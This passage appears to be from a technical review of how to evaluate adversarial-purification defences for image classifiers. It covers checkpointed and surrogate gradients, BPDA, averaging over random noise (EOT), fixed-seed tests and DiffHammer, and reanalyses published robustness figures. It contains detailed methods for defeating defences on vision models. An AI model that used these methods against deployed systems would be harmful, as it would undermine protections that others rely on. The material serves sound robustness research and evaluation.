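The 100% error from mismatched times does not determine the gradient's direction, although Kassis and colleagues interpret the error as meaning that the gradient is nearly at right angles to the correct one. A gradient in the correct direction but twice as long would also have an error of 100%, and using it would not change a signed attack. A gradient of the correct length but at right angles to the correct one would have an error of 141%. Counting how many signs differ would have been a better measure of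 the harm to PGD.

Their reruns of DiffHammer and DiffAttack with corrected gradients show the effect on attacks more clearly. The earlier figures come from the DiffHammer paper. The reruns used WRN-70-16, with 100 iterations, ten noise samples and 256 images. An image counts as robust here only if it is correctly classified after each of ten random purifications, so the figures are much lower than those from a single purification.

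| Purifier and attack | Earlier gradients | Corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure, DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% |
| GDMP, DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% |

Robust accuracy fell by more than half in every row. But the corrections were applied together, so the table does not show how much each one contributed.

The most extreme case is MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. An attack that omits the guidance gradients therefore has no useful gradient. MimicDiffusion's designers reported 92.67% accuracy with WRN-28-10. When the attack included the guidance gradients and used 128 noise samples, accuracy fell to 2.73%, with the attack counted as successful if any of 128 purifications gave a wrong result. This success criterion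 accounts for only part of the fall, since the attack still reduced accuracy to 25.78% when it had to fool a majority of the 128.

The evidence for ordinary DiffPure is weaker. Liu and colleagues reported 62.11% using checkpointing, and Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference from their own 48.05% to faulty gradients. But they say only that several earlier implementations "likely" relied on torchsde, and they used 128 noise samples, while earlier studies typically used 10 to 20. They also leave out the 45.83% that Li and colleagues obtained with checkpointing before DiffBreak appeared. That similar result suggests that at least one earlier implementation worked well.

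Kassis and colleagues also compared the exact gradient with a correct surrogate. With a majority vote over ten purifications, DiffPure kept 43.75% accuracy against the surrogate and 39.45% against the exact gradient. They call this unequivocal proof that the exact gradient is better. The difference is 11 images out of 256, in the same direction as the difference between Lee and Kim's result with a surrogate and the result of Li and colleagues. Together, the two differences suggest that using the surrogate weakens the attack on DiffPure by roughly 5 points.

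### Choosing among the methods

The table compares the methods for a purifier with 100 steps. It assumes that the adjoint solver takes as many steps as the purifier.

| Method | Steps of activations in memory | Network runs per gradient | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 1 | 200 forward, 100 backward | the solver's path drifts from the real one |
| Checkpointing, 10 images saved | 10 | 200 forward, 100 backward | none if the rerun matches |
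| Checkpointing, all images saved | 1 | 200 forward, 100 backward | none if the rerun matches |
| Surrogate with 20 steps | 20 | 20 forward, 20 backward | gradient of a shorter purifier |
| DiffAttack | 1 | 200 forward, 100 backward | none in the gradient, but a different loss |

If the purifier is short enough to fit in memory, direct back-propagation is the simplest and least error-prone choice. Lee and Kim could use it for ADP, an earlier purifier with at most eight steps. For a longer purifier, the reported result should come from checkpointing with every image saved. The adjoint method needs just as much computation and saves only the 1.2 MB that the stored images take up.

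The surrogate is useful because it is fast. If a backward run takes as much computation as two forward runs, checkpointing through 100 steps takes almost seven times as much as using a surrogate with 20. Kassis and colleagues consider this unimportant, since attackers can prepare their images in advance and memory is the real limit. Time matters more to an evaluator. Lee and Kim estimate that one experiment with only 30 network calls per purification takes almost ten days on a single GPU. It therefore makes sense to use the surrogate to choose the loss, the step size and the number of noise samples, then run the best attack with checkpointing. If computing time is too short for that, it is better to test fewer images than to cut the iterations or samples, because a smaller test set makes the result less precise but doesn't weaken the attack.

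DiffAttack's extra loss is worth trying on images where the ordinary loss has failed. It adds no network calls per gradient, because its terms are differentiated in the same backward pass.

Practice among designers still varied in 2026: AMRM-Pure's designers attacked it with full gradients, whereas TARO's main results rest on an approximate one.

Anyone who uses checkpointing should test it before running the attack. One test is to shorten the purifier to five steps and compute the gradient directly and with checkpointing, using the same noise. The two gradients should agree except for rounding. This test can miss the mismatched times, because that error was small in short runs and grew with length. A second test is to run the full purifier and compare every recomputed image with the one from the original forward pass. Kassis and colleagues checked their own code this way and required an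 exact match at every step. For a guided purifier, both tests can pass while the guidance gradient is missing, because the images are correct even when the software has not recorded how they depend on the input. A finite-difference check on the whole defence, with the random numbers held fixed, will catch that error.

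## Replacing the backward pass with an approximation

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient, but some purifiers, such as those that round pixel values or call an outside program, have no useful gradient. The usual workaround is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It broke several of the 2018 defences, and designers of long iterative purifiers later treated it as the strongest attack they needed to withstand. But against many of those purifiers, the simplest form of BPDA misses most of the adversarial examples that a better gradient finds.

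### The attack step by step

Suppose the defence computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the part without a useful derivative. The attacker first chooses a differentiable function $\tilde g$ whose outputs are close to those of $g$. Each iteration of the outer attack then goes as follows.

1. Run the real purifier on the current image and keep its output, $z = g(x)$.
2. Back-propagate the classifier's loss as far as $z$, which gives $v = \nabla\ell(z)$.
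3. Multiply by the derivative of the substitute in place of the real one: $d = J_{\tilde g}(x)^\top v$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step using $d$, and project the result back into the budget.

The attacker tests the finished image on the real defence, so a poor approximation can make the attack fail but cannot produce a false success.

The identity approximation sets $\tilde g(x) = x$, so step 3 changes nothing and $d = v$. Athalye and colleagues justify this for purifiers whose output is close to their input, as a denoiser's should be. They note that this is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville described in 2013 for training networks whose units switch on or off. Such a unit has no useful derivative, so the training program passes the gradient back as though the unit had copied its input. BPDA generalises this to any smooth substitute.

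The substitute belongs only on the backward pass. If the attacker also uses the identity on the forward pass, the attack ignores the purifier and becomes an ordinary attack on the static model. For example, suppose a purifier rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10, and the classifier fails when the purified value is above 103. An attacker who ignores the rounding and wants the smallest successful change raises a pixel from 100 to 104 and stops, but the defence rounds 104 back to 100 and the attack fails. An attacker who runs the real rounding sees that 104 still becomes 100 and keeps going to 106, which rounds to 110 and makes the classifier fail.

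Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding. Even with the correct forward pass, BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly inaccurate. They add that an attacker can also use BPDA on a differentiable network if its real gradient is unhelpful.

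### Thermometer encoding

With $l$ levels, thermometer encoding turns a pixel value $x$ into $l$ bits, and bit $k$ is 1 if $x > k/l$. The identity will not do as a substitute here, because one number goes in and $l$ bits come out. Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\left(\max\left(x - k/l,\ 0\right),\ 1\right)$$

which is zero up to the threshold and rises in a straight line above it. For a value of 0.66 and ten levels, it gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. They write that rounding these numbers down recovers the code, but that would give ten zeros. Rounding up gives 1111110000, the correct code. The slip makes no difference to the attack, which takes only the derivative from $\hat\tau$.

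That derivative is 1 for each bit that is on and 0 for each bit that is off, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the classifier's gradients for the bits that are on. This gradient is only a rough guide. If an attacker with a budget of 0.031 raises a pixel from 0.68 to 0.711, the seventh bit turns on, but the gradient at 0.68 includes only the first six. A pixel at 0.65 cannot reach any threshold within the budget. The attack still works, perhaps because neighbouring bits tend to affect the classifier in similar ways and an attacker who can change thousands of pixels can succeed even if some move the wrong way.

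The defence's designers had built their own attack, which searches over the encoded bits. That attack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a defended network without adversarial training to 50% at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced the same network's accuracy to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, which is no better than an undefended network.

BPDA also cut the adversarially trained version's accuracy from 80% to 30%, because that network had trained only against the designers' weaker attack. The designers' own results were already suspicious, because images computed on a different, adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, and an attacker who can't see the defence should not do better than one who can.

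### PixelDefend

The identity approximation is a more natural fit for PixelDefend. This defence uses a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, to work through the image and choose probable values within a fixed distance of the input. This limit keeps the output close to the input, as the approximation requires.

BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a claimed 46% to 9%, using a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean images. Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a later version of the generative model, because a trained copy was available, so the defence they attacked differed slightly from the original. The substitution is unlikely to explain the 37-point difference. When they combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

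PixelDefend makes thousands of choices, each depending on earlier ones, yet the identity still works as an approximation of its backward pass. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to whether the approximation will work, and it is more useful to look at how the output of the whole loop changes when the input changes slightly.

### How the error grows

Suppose a purifier for two-pixel images takes plain gradient descent steps of size 0.1 on $E(z) = \tfrac12 z_2^2$. The curvature is 0 along the first pixel and 1 along the second, so each step leaves $z_1$ unchanged and multiplies $z_2$ by 0.9. If the classifier's gradient at the purified image is $(1, 10)$, the full gradient after $T$ steps is $(1,\ 10\times0.9^T)$, but the identity attack always uses $(1, 10)$.

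The table shows how much the loss rises per unit of perturbation for an attacker limited by Euclidean distance.

| Inner steps | Full gradient | Gain with the identity | Gain with the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 9) | 9.05 | 9.06 |
| 10 | (1, 3.49) | 3.57 | 3.63 |
| 20 | (1, 1.22) | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| 40 | (1, 0.15) | 0.25 | 1.01 |

After one purifier step, the identity approximation gives an almost optimal attack direction. After 40 steps, the purifier shrinks a change in the second pixel to about 1.5% of its size, but the identity attack still uses nearly its whole perturbation budget on that pixel, so it gains about a quarter of what the full gradient gains.

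An attack that uses only the signs loses nothing in this example. Both gradients have two positive entries, so both attacks raise both pixels by the full amount. Signs go wrong only when the purifier mixes pixels. Suppose instead that $E(z) = \tfrac14(z_1-z_2)^2$, which has the same two curvatures but pulls neighbouring pixels together. Each step preserves their average and multiplies their difference by 0.9. If the classifier's gradient is $(11, -9)$, the full gradient after $T$ steps is

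$$\left(1 + 10\times0.9^T,\ \ 1 - 10\times0.9^T\right)$$

Up to 21 steps, the second entry is negative, and a signed attack using the identity does exactly as well as one using the full gradient. At 22 steps, the second entry turns positive. The identity attack still lowers the second pixel when it should raise it, though at first this reduces its gain only slightly. After 40 steps, it gains 0.30 per unit of budget, compared with 2.00 for the correct signs. Accidentally detaching the inner gradient in code causes the same error.

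When a defence's inner loop takes signed steps, the main possible source of error in the identity attack is the jumps that occur when signs flip, but these jumps do not always matter. A defence that Mao and colleagues published in 2021 runs 40 PGD steps on each image, and it had 63.8% robust accuracy under transfer attacks. Croce and colleagues attacked it using BPDA with 16 random samples per gradient and reduced this to 58.4%, one point below the static model, which removed the defence's whole apparent gain. They used smaller batches than the designers had, which may have weakened the defence, but transfer attacks gave nearly the same result at both batch sizes.

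### BPDA against direct gradients

Diffusion purifiers take plain steps with a network that mixes all the pixels, so one would expect the identity to be a poor approximation of their backward pass. Lee and Kim tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and included DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, for comparison. The right-hand column gives the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results for each defence.

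| Purifier | BPDA | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |

BPDA was the strongest white-box attack in the original evaluations of GDMP and DISCO. A fourth purifier, ADP, lost about 33 points in the same comparison. For GDMP and DiffPure, the better gradient came from a surrogate with fewer denoising steps, so these gaps may understate how much the identity approximation weakens the attack. On DiffPure, the identity produced a weaker attack than the inaccurate adjoint gradient, which left 74.38%.

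In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped how several purifiers change a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG compression returned something close to the input, while diffusion purifiers made stronger, structured changes even though there was no perturbation to remove. They concluded that a diffusion purifier is too far from the identity function for BPDA to work.

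This is plausible but incomplete, because an attack depends on derivatives and the maps compare outputs. A purifier that added the same fixed pattern to every image could be far from the identity but have exactly the same derivative. Conversely, a perfect projection onto the set of realistic images would leave every clean image unchanged, but its derivative would differ from the identity's because it would delete most small perturbations. Showing that the derivative is at fault would require perturbing the input and measuring how much of the change survives purification.

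Their attack results don't show how well the identity approximates each purifier either. Wang and colleagues computed all their adversarial images on one surrogate, a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, and then tested them on other purifiers. They used an ImageNet-compatible dataset and a perturbation budget of 4/255. With the identity approximation, the attack fooled the classifier on 77.6% of images behind a mean filter, 54.2% behind JPEG compression and 15.8% behind DiffPure. The identity replaced the surrogate's derivative in every case, so the differences show how well the same set of images still fools the classifier after different purifiers.

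With gradients through the surrogate, attack success rose from 15.8% to 63.6% against DiffPure and from 52.1% to 80.4% on average over all targets.

### A 2025 defence under both attacks

Some designers still report results with the identity approximation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SSNI, which extends existing diffusion purifiers. It uses a second network to estimate how far an image is from the distribution of clean images, and adds more noise to images that are further away. Sun and colleagues tested it with PGD using surrogate gradients, which they treat as the main test, and with BPDA using the identity. Both attacks averaged each gradient over 20 random samples. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the version of SSNI that performed better overall.

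| Purifier | No attack | Identity | Surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71% | 81.90% | 47.98% |
| DiffPure with SSNI | 93.29% | 82.10% | 48.63% |
| GDMP | 92.45% | 79.88% | 36.72% |
| GDMP with SSNI | 94.08% | 80.99% | 40.95% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.10% | 88.40% | 56.05% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier with SSNI | 93.55% | 87.30% | 56.45% |

Using the identity attack overestimates robust accuracy by at least 30 points in every row. Against Lee and Kim's purifier without SSNI, it lowers accuracy by less than two points relative to clean accuracy.

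The identity attack also gives a misleading comparison between defences. DiffPure and GDMP differ by two points under the identity attack and by eleven under the surrogate gradient. A designer who had only the identity results would think the two about equally robust, and might also conclude that SSNI slightly harms Lee and Kim's purifier. The better attack shows no clear effect of SSNI on robustness. SSNI's best-supported benefit is a gain of two to four points in clean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the attack.

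Wang and colleagues later attacked SSNI as well. Their identity attack succeeded 64.0% of the time, and their attack using gradients through the surrogate succeeded 91.2% of the time. The identity attack did better than it had against JPEG compression, even though SSNI is a diffusion purifier. One possible reason is that SSNI adds little noise to images it scores as nearly clean, and many images perturbed by 4/255 may fall in that category.

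### Keeping more of the loop

The identity is only the simplest substitute. An attacker who cannot differentiate the whole inner loop can often keep part of it.

One way is to let the inner loop finish and then treat its result as fixed. Croce and colleagues did this with the defence by Chen and colleagues, which adds optimised corrections $u^*$ to the activations of each layer. The corrections depend on the image, so the full gradient of the loss has two terms:

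$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial u^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}$$

The first term is the derivative of the final forward pass with the corrections held constant, and ordinary back-propagation computes it. The second accounts for how the optimiser's corrections change with the image. The attack drops the second term but recomputes $u^*$ at every iteration, so the forward pass is always correct. Dropping the term introduces little error if the corrections respond weakly to the image, or if small changes in them barely affect the classifier.

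Chen and colleagues gave two reasons why an adaptive attack was infeasible, neither of which holds. The classifier can fail with non-zero corrections, so an attacker does not have to steer them towards zero, which was their first reason. They also wrote that the gradients of the optimisation were too difficult to calculate, but the attacker needs only an approximate gradient.

Croce and colleagues trained their own version of the defence, because no trained model was public, and tested it at a budget of 2/255, where its designers had claimed 50% robust accuracy. Adversarial examples made with 20-step PGD on the static model reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 34.5%. 20-step PGD with the approximate gradient reduced it to 9.5%, and APGD to 5.6%. The static model's robust accuracy is 0.0%, so the defence adds some robustness, but it takes 59 times as long to classify an image. The fall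 from 34.5% to 9.5% is good evidence that the approximate gradient helps, because both attacks used the same number of steps.

Another option is to use the images that the purifier passes through on its way. The defence by Shi and colleagues adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. It takes five PGD steps for each of its eleven budgets. The identity approximation would use the classifier's gradient at the final image only. Croce and colleagues averaged it over the intermediate images $z_1,\dots,z_T$:

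$$d = \frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\nabla\ell(z_k)$$

They reasoned that this pushes every intermediate image towards a wrong class. It may also help when the purifier switches to a different budget, because a direction that works for many intermediate images is less likely to fail than one that worked only for the previous final image.

APGD with this average and 1,000 iterations reduced accuracy to 3.7%, compared with a reported 51.02%. The reported figure came from a one-step attack on the static model, so the two attacks differ in target, number of steps and gradient. Croce and colleagues give no result for the plain identity under the same attack, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed.

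A third approach computes the attack on a copy of the defence with a shorter loop. Hedge Defense purifies inputs with 20 PGD steps. Croce and colleagues attacked a copy that uses five, with BPDA and averaging over the random starts, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. The copy also changes the forward pass, which is normally a mistake, but it keeps the classifier and the purifier's objective. Croce and colleagues compared this attack with a transfer attack from the static model, for three classifiers.

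| Static model, attacked directly | Hedge Defense, images from the static model | Hedge Defense, images from the 5-step copy |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% |

The shorter copy removed nearly all of the defence's apparent benefit in each case. It applies the idea behind Lee and Kim's surrogate to a loop of signed steps.

### A defence that resisted BPDA

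Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, designed a defence to exploit the weakness of BPDA. Before the main classifier receives an image, an inner loop attacks that image using a small second network. The loop starts from a random point and takes 13 signed steps that push the second network's output towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. It may change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, over six times the attacker's limit of 0.031. The main classifier is trained on images processed the same way.

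The transformation was meant to be far from the identity, and the experiments show that BPDA with the identity weakens as that distance grows. When the second network was untrained, its attack had little systematic effect on the image, and accuracy under BPDA was 30.6% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under BPDA rose to about 63% with longer training of the second network and to 80.5% with adversarial training, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The rise could mean that the defence became more robust, but it could equally mean that the attack became less suitable.

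Xiao and Zheng also tried BPDA with a separate substitute for each operation in the loop. They replaced the sign function with $v/(1+|v|)$ or the hyperbolic tangent, and gave the projection a smooth derivative. They switched off the random start to isolate the effect of these substitutes. The attack found adversarial examples when the loop had one or two steps and hardly any when it had more than four. In their view, each step adds some approximation error, which accumulates over many steps until the gradient is useless. A 10% error in the gradient at every step would grow to about 245% after 13 steps if the errors all reinforced one another.

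That account explains why the attack failed, but not whether adversarial examples exist. The substitutes may also have approximated the sign function poorly. For an inner gradient of 0.01, the sign is 1, while $v/(1+|v|)$ is about 0.0099. Unless the inner gradients were much larger than 1, the backward pass corresponded to a loop that barely moves the image, whereas the real loop moves it a long way. A steeper function would match the sign better, but its derivative would be close to zero almost everywhere, which is the original problem.

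The real loop is also hard to approximate with any gradient. Each inner step moves a pixel by about 0.033, so one flipped sign can change the pixel by 0.067, more than twice the attacker's whole budget. Xiao and Zheng estimated derivatives of the transformation by finite differences and found that they vanished for very small changes to the input and fluctuated severely for larger ones. This supports their claim that the gradient is hard to estimate. They attribute the robustness to that difficulty, but gradient masking is defined by the same difficulty.

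The rival interpretation is that adversarial examples exist but the defence prevents BPDA from finding them. Xiao and Zheng's results give this some support. Their most effective attack on CIFAR-10 was a transfer attack from an independently trained network, which left 78.1% accuracy, while the best BPDA attack left 80.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the transfer attack left 40.2% and BPDA left 47.9%. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern, in which attacks without access to the model outperform attacks with access, as a sign of masked gradients.

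Xiao and Zheng compared their defence with an adversarially trained model, using the same architecture for the main classifier. The HopSkipJump and GenAttack attacks in the table only query the model and need no gradient.

| Attack | Adversarially trained model | Xiao and Zheng's defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Transfer | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.1% | 82.0% |
| GenAttack | 78.4% | 81.9% |
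| Best attack using gradients | 42.7% (PGD) | 80.2% (BPDA) |

The paper's headline comparison is between the new defence's 78.1% accuracy under a transfer attack and the adversarially trained model's 42.7% under PGD with working gradients. In the left column, the attacks without gradients left the adversarially trained model with at least 72% accuracy, so their failure against the new defence is weak evidence that it is robust. Only the transfer attack tested both models on similar terms, and it lowered accuracy by 4.8 points for the new defence and 4.2 for the adversarially trained model. The HopSkipJump result is the best evidence for Xiao and Zheng's defence, since the attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by almost ten points and theirs by only one. But they ran it with default settings, and the defence's random outputs may have disrupted it.

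To get around the long loop, Xiao and Zheng also attacked versions of the defence with one to three inner steps and transferred the images to the full version. Accuracy stayed at about 81%. However, each shorter version had its own separately trained classifier, so the images had to transfer between classifiers as well as from a short loop to a long one. The five-step copy of Hedge Defense kept the classifier unchanged. Xiao and Zheng also trained a network to imitate the whole transformation and used it as the substitute in the backward pass. The network overfitted its training images, and accuracy under the attack was 81.1%.

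Masking therefore seems likely to account for at least part of the 78.1%. Some of the robustness may still be real, because the classifier was trained on images with perturbations far larger than the attacker's. A fairer test would keep the trained classifier, generate adversarial images with the inner loop cut to two steps, where BPDA still works, and then try those images on the full 13 steps. Another would average the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images, which would take little extra code.

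## Separating randomness from a lost gradient

Xiao and Zheng had to switch off their defence's random start before they could judge the effect of a smoother backward pass. Many purifiers also need their randomness switched off, because they draw noise as well as iterate, and an attack on them can fail for two reasons at once. The gradient through the loop may be wrong or close to zero. Even a correct gradient may hold only for one draw of noise that the defence will never repeat. Averaging over more draws helps only with the second problem, so an evaluator needs to know which one is present.

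### Averaging over the noise

Write $P(x; r)$ for a purifier that uses the random numbers $r$. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) runs the defence $k$ times on the same image and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g_k(x) = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(P(x;r_i)),\,y\big)$$

If the derivative for one pixel varies between draws with standard deviation $s$, the average of $k$ draws has standard deviation $s/\sqrt k$. Halving this standard deviation therefore takes four times as many draws.

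Suppose a pixel's derivative is roughly normally distributed across draws, with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. A single draw has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging reduces this to 19% with 20 draws and 2% with 100. Each outer step of a signed attack draws fresh noise, so wrong signs partly cancel over the run. The attack can therefore tolerate some of them, and the total number of draws matters as well as the number per step.

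EOT estimates the gradient of the average loss, but only if the defence is smooth enough for the average of the derivatives to equal the derivative of the average. Suppose a defence adds uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to a pixel value and rounds the result to a whole number. The average output equals the input, so its derivative is 1. But each draw has a derivative of 0, so averaging the derivatives over any number of draws also gives 0. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the average loss at nearby inputs.

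### Fixing the seed

The quickest test is to give the defence the same random numbers on every run and attack it without EOT. Let $A_r(\delta)$ be 1 if the perturbation $\delta$ fools the defence under noise $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb E_r\Big[\max_\delta A_r(\delta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\delta\,\mathbb E_r\big[A_r(\delta)\big]$$

The left side describes an attacker who knows the noise and can tailor the perturbation to it. The right side describes one who must choose the perturbation before the noise is drawn. With one try per image, the fixed-seed defence is therefore at least as easy to fool, averaged over seeds. If the attack still fails, the noise was not the only obstacle, and the evaluator should check the gradient against finite differences. If accuracy drops sharply, the noise was hindering the attack, though it may also give some real protection. The threat model of Croce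 and colleagues doesn't let the attacker see the state of the random number generator, so a fixed-seed result helps diagnose the failure but doesn't measure the defence's robust accuracy.

The defence by Mao and colleagues draws random image transformations and compares each image with others in its batch. In this test, fixing the seed and dropping EOT lowered its robust accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%, compared with 59.4% for the static model. Randomness therefore accounted for about two points of robust accuracy against this attack, and the 40-step inner loop added no measurable robustness. Both attacks used the identity approximation, so a better gradient might lower both figures.

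A fixed-seed test on DiffPure points to both randomness and a lost gradient. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with APGD. Accuracy was 88% with fresh noise on each run, 83% when the defence alternated between two seeds, and 67% with one seed. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, which they treat as deterministic, rather than the noise.

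But PGD with a better gradient and 20 EOT samples reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.84% with its randomness intact. By the inequality above, the fixed-seed version should be no more robust than that, so about 20 of its 67 percentage points probably reflect a poor gradient. Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code, and DiffPure's designers had relied on the adjoint method. This split is approximate because the two studies used different test images.

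### Measuring the variance

An evaluator can also measure the noise directly by computing two independent EOT gradients at the same image and taking the cosine of the angle between them. In an image with thousands of pixels, this is approximately

$$c \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + S^2/k}$$

where $\mu$ is the true average gradient and $S^2$ is the variance of one draw, summed over all pixels. If 20 samples give a cosine of 0.2, then $S^2$ is 80 times $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, and reaching a cosine of 0.8 would take about 320 samples. A cosine near 1 rules out sampling noise as the main problem, but two wrong gradients can also agree perfectly.

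For one CIFAR-10 image behind DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues computed 20 EOT gradients at each sample count $k$ and measured the distance between them. The distance fell steeply up to about 64 samples and then levelled off, so they recommend at least 64 where accuracy matters and consider ten a practical minimum. However, a $1/\sqrt k$ curve always seems to level off when plotted this way. Whether 64 samples are enough depends on the size of the average gradient, which differs between images and shrinks in a long contracting loop.

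### Raising the number of samples

The last test is to increase the number of samples until robust accuracy stops falling. Wang, Fu and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 20 samples in their attack in *DiffHammer* (2024). DiffPure's accuracy was 43.98%, 42.54% and 41.13%, so it was still falling slowly. For LM, a purifier that takes five gradient steps to reduce a diffusion model's denoising error, accuracy was 23.63%, 16.15% and 15.64%, so ten samples were nearly enough.

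The number of samples the defence uses does not show how many the attack needs. In their tests of TARO, Wesego and Rooshenas give the attack and the defence 20 samples each to keep the computation comparable between purifiers. The original evaluation of AAOpt gave the defence more samples than the attack. A real attacker can draw as many as time allows. Accuracy can also level off far too high if the gradient is biased, as it did for ADP.

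### A worked evaluation: ADP

Yoon and colleagues proposed ADP (Adaptive Denoising Purification) in 2021. It uses a score network, which estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. The purifier adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and then takes ten steps:

$$x_0 = x + \xi, \qquad x_i = x_{i-1} + \alpha_{i-1}\,s(x_{i-1})$$

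Here $s$ is the score network's output and $\alpha_{i-1}$ is a step size that depends on the image. The noise amounts to 64 levels out of 255, eight times the attacker's budget. ADP repeats the procedure ten times with fresh noise and averages the classifier's probabilities.

One prediction therefore takes 100 purification steps. Each step calls the score network twice, once to find the direction and once to set the step size, which makes 200 calls. The classifier runs ten times, so the total is 210 network calls, compared with one for the static model. Croce and colleagues measured an inference time 176 times that of the static model.

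Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their strongest attack was PGD with EOT and the identity approximation, so it already allowed for the noise. It replaced the derivative of all ten steps with the identity, although the true derivative of one step is easy to write down:

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial x_{i-1}} = I + \alpha_{i-1}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{i-1}} + s\,(\nabla\alpha_{i-1})^\top$$

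BPDA was unnecessary because ADP contains nothing that blocks differentiation. Inference consists only of forward passes through the score network and the classifier, with no projection, sign or rounding. The score network outputs the direction directly, so the purifier doesn't compute an inner gradient that the software could detach. The ten steps are also few enough for ordinary back-propagation.

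Croce and colleagues computed gradients through ADP's purifier, using 10 APGD steps and 200 noise samples per gradient, which requires at least 40,000 forward calls to the score network for each image. Robust accuracy on 1,000 images fell to 33.7%. The static model's robust accuracy is 0.0%, so ADP may still provide some robustness, but less than half of what its designers reported.

This attack changed the gradient, the optimiser and the number of samples at once. Lee and Kim's work makes it possible to separate the effects of these changes, although their version of ADP takes at most eight steps.

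| Evaluation | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | identity | PGD with EOT | 69.71% |
| Lee and Kim | identity | BPDA with EOT | 66.91% |
| Croce and colleagues | full | APGD, 10 steps, 200 samples | 33.7% |
| Lee and Kim | full | PGD, 200 steps, 20 samples | 33.48% |
| Lee and Kim | full | AutoAttack | 59.53% |

Both identity attacks averaged over noise and still left accuracy at about 67% or higher, so the gradient was the main obstacle. The two strongest attacks give accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, although one uses 2,000 noise samples in ten steps and the other uses 4,000 in 200 steps. More samples would probably not lower accuracy much, though a different kind of attack still could.

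### Why AutoAttack can be weaker than PGD

ADP was 26 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD when both attacks used the full gradient. For DiffPure the gap was 17 points (63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD), but it shrank to about two points under a Euclidean budget of 0.5 (81.70% and 79.45%).

Lee and Kim note that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences. The reason may be how it uses loss values. APGD, its main component, reduces its step size when the loss stops rising and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. On a random defence, a high loss may only mean a lucky draw of noise, so APGD can settle on an image that fails under the next draw. PGD, by contrast, follows a fixed schedule and never compares losses. APGD worked well on ADP with 200 samples per step, which fits this explanation, since that many samples make both the losses and the gradients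 much less noisy.

### When averaging cancels useful directions

EOT assumes that one perturbation can fool the classifier under most draws of noise. Wang and colleagues object that diffusion purifiers often violate this assumption. Different draws may push a perturbed image of a cat towards different breeds of dog, each of which requires a different perturbation. EOT then averages gradients that point in conflicting directions.

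Suppose raising a pixel by 3 fools half the draws, lowering it by 3 fools the other half, and the loss gradients for the two halves are equal in size and opposite in sign. The average gradient is zero, so an attacker who follows it leaves the pixel unchanged and fools no draws instead of half. Using more samples makes this worse, because it brings the estimate closer to zero.

DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of draws that share a weakness and attack only that group. Each iteration works as follows.

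1. Purify the image with several draws of noise. For each draw $i$, compute the loss $L_i$ and its gradient $v_i$ at the purified image.
2. Find one shift $\Delta$ of the purified images that would fool as many draws as possible, using the linear estimate $L_i + \Delta^\top v_i$ for each new loss.
3. Give each draw a weight $q_i = \sigma(L_i + \Delta^\top v_i)$, where $\sigma$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Draws that the shift would fool get weights near 1.
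4. Average the gradients $v_i$ with these weights, and back-propagate the result through one representative purification.

Back-propagating through one purification instead of ten saves about 90% of the computation in that stage. In an ablation, back-propagating through all ten lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only another 3.5 points.

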